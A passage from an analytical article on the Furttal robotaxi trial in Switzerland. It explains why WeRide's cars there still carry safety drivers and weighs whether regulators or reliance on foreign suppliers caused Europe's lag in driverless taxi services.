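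Waymo completed that many rides about every two minutes across its ten cities in March 2026, based on the weekly total in the University of St. Gallen's report. The gap per car is much smaller. WeRide's *Global Expansion Accelerates* (2025) reports that each WeRide car in Guangzhou, where the service runs around the clock, completed up to 25 trips a day. That is about one an hour at best, compared with slightly more than one every four hours for a Furttal car in service. WeRide had also used promotional offers to attract passengers. The Furttal's low total is therefore due mostly to its three cars and four-hour day, and less to how rarely each car is booked.

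Few other companies have chosen a place like the Furttal. Researchers at the University of St. Gallen attribute this to a conflict between profit and public benefit. City trips are more profitable because they are short, numerous and easy to pool, while country trips are longer and more often taken alone. Yet robotaxis probably do more good where there are few buses. The researchers therefore suggest making them part of subsidised public transport in some regions, and iamo is an early test of this idea.

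### Why WeRide needs a safety driver here and not in Abu Dhabi

WeRide and Uber began driverless commercial rides in Abu Dhabi in November 2025, starting on Yas Island. FEDRO's permit for the Furttal took effect the same month. WeRide described it to investors as a "driverless permit". According to Quartr's *WeRide (WRD) Q3 2025 earnings summary*, the company expected to launch a fully driverless public service in Zurich in the first half of 2026.

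WeRide's description was misleading, because the permit allows driverless operation only once the organisers have proved the cars safe. Still, Swiss rules never prohibited driverless operation, but the organisers decided against it for these prototypes.

The vehicles partly explain why the Furttal service still has safety drivers. In Abu Dhabi, WeRide uses a different model, the Robotaxi GXR. A car with nobody at the wheel must be able to steer and brake after a fault, and the partners have not said how much backup equipment the converted Ariyas have. Swiss rules did not require them to convert an ordinary car. FEDRO's overview shows that the office individually approved the Apollo RT6 cars that PostBus uses for AmiGo, a model Baidu designed as a robotaxi. But AmiGo's cars still have safety drivers too, so a purpose-built vehicle alone would not have been enough to remove them.

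A new place also requires new evidence, as WeRide's practice in Abu Dhabi shows. When the company extended its service to downtown districts in February 2026, it put a specialist back on board there, although its cars were already driving without one elsewhere in the city, according to WeRide (2026). It had been running robotaxis in Abu Dhabi since 2021 and took about four years to reach driverless commercial service. The Ariyas first appeared in the Furttal in August 2025.

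Zagreb moved faster than the Furttal. Its first driverless rides came five months after the paid service opened, and by then the fleet had covered more than 200,000 km. Even on generous assumptions, the Furttal cars had driven themselves about half that distance by the end of October 2026, after almost a year with a permit. A small fleet keeps the trial cheap, but it takes longer to show that the cars are ready to run driverless.

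Differences in roads and weather are a weaker explanation. Abu Dhabi has no snow and little rain, but WeRide also runs driverless cars in Beijing, which has cold winters, and in Guangzhou, where traffic is hardly easier than in Otelfingen. Cars trained in those cities still need practice on the Furttal's village streets and country roads to provide evidence that they can drive safely there.

WeRide's driverless staff shuttles at Zurich Airport fit this explanation, since they keep to a fixed route away from public roads. The Furttal cars have safety drivers mainly because the organisers chose prototypes and haven't collected enough evidence to let the cars drive without them.

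### Did caution make Europe late?

Le News, reporting on the Furttal service's opening, expressed the common view that American and Chinese firms tested at scale and learned from millions of journeys, while Europe's regulators and carmakers were more cautious and fell behind.

Europe is clearly behind in driverless rides for paying passengers. According to the University of St. Gallen's report, Europe has more robotaxi projects than any other region, but most are small, confined to limited areas and closed to the public. It is less clear how much of this lag regulators caused.

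Companies in London can't be blamed for lacking approval to run driverless taxis, because the rules for it don't exist yet. When Uber and Wayve launched there in September 2026, no company had begun the approval process, and the city's transport authority had not yet issued its guidelines. Lyft, which plans to run Baidu's cars in London, said it was waiting for those guidelines.

EU rules may also put investors off. EU-wide approval for driverless cars covers at most 1,500 a year, according to Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*. That would be very few sales for a mass producer deciding whether to spend years developing a robotaxi, though the limit isn't holding back today's services, since Hamburg has only five vans.

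Switzerland was late as well. Its law on driverless vehicles only came into force in March 2025, and cantons can put off assessing applications for regular services until 2028.

The lack of permit applications in Germany, however, suggests that regulators are not the main obstacle. The federal motor transport authority, KBA, told Lider that no EU carmaker had applied for a permit to operate Level 4 vehicles under German law or for EU approval of a small series. Croatia's prime minister had suggested that Verne's project was still waiting for a German approval, and Lider used the KBA's answer to question whether German bureaucracy was to blame. A demanding procedure can discourage companies from applying at all, so regulators may still be part of the problem. But the KBA's answer makes it hard to argue that finished European robotaxis were waiting for approval.

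By mid-October 2026, four months after announcing a robotaxi service in Zurich, Uber and WeRide had not applied to FEDRO. They have moved faster in Spain. According to *WeRide targets Madrid Robotaxi service launch by end-2026* (Monika, 2026), WeRide obtained a permit in September to test on public roads there, and the companies aim to open in Madrid by the end of 2026. FEDRO's review therefore can't explain why Zurich is behind, though the companies may have found the Spanish rules easier to meet.

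The Swiss authorities were not slow to allow trials, which FEDRO has approved since 2015. But the early shuttles were too slow to make good use of the permits, and looser rules would hardly have turned them into robotaxis.

The missing vehicles suggest another cause, which is dependence on foreign suppliers. Switzerland has LOXO, which automates delivery vans, but the country's robotaxi projects all depend on Chinese driving systems. Verne planned its own car, but after delays it also turned to Chinese technology, using converted electric cars from China and Pony.ai's software, cash.ch reported. A country that buys the technology usually has to wait until the supplier has finished supplying its home market.

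Britain shows that having a domestic developer helps but doesn't guarantee a fast rollout. Wayve has tested in London since 2018, and its vice president of operations, Kaity Fischer, praised the government's clear legal approach, according to *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London* (Ziady, 2026). Wayve needs the government's approval, which gives it a reason to praise the rules. But Fischer also said that Wayve had no strict timetable for removing its supervisors and wanted a strong safety record first, so at least some of the caution in London comes from the company itself.

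WeRide lost US$43.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, about three times the planned cost of the whole Furttal project over up to five years. American and Chinese investors have covered such losses for years, hoping for a huge market later. SBB and two cantons can pay for a useful trial, but they could not have financed the development of a driving system.

A company with a limited number of expensive cars will also tend to send them to big cities first. The St. Gallen report cites an estimate that each vehicle costs more than US$200,000. Waymo has announced services in London, Munich and Madrid, which each have well over a million residents, but has only registered a branch in Zurich, which has fewer than half a million. Market size isn't the only factor, because Zagreb isn't a large city either, but it had a local company determined to run robotaxis, which brought in a Chinese supplier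 when its own plans fell behind.

Regulators explain only a small part of Switzerland's delay so far. Different rules could have attracted a foreign supplier somewhat earlier, but they would not have created a Swiss company comparable to Waymo.

Waiting has had some advantages, since Switzerland can use technology that others paid to develop and learn from their mistakes. A CNN investigation cited by Ziady found that Waymo's cars had run red lights and driven into oncoming traffic, even though the company's own analysis shows far fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. Caution may have greater disadvantages from now on, because the suppliers are in Europe and choosing where to go next. If a robotaxi company has a car ready for regular service in 2027 and a canton waits until March 2028 to look at the application, the canton itself will be causing the delay.
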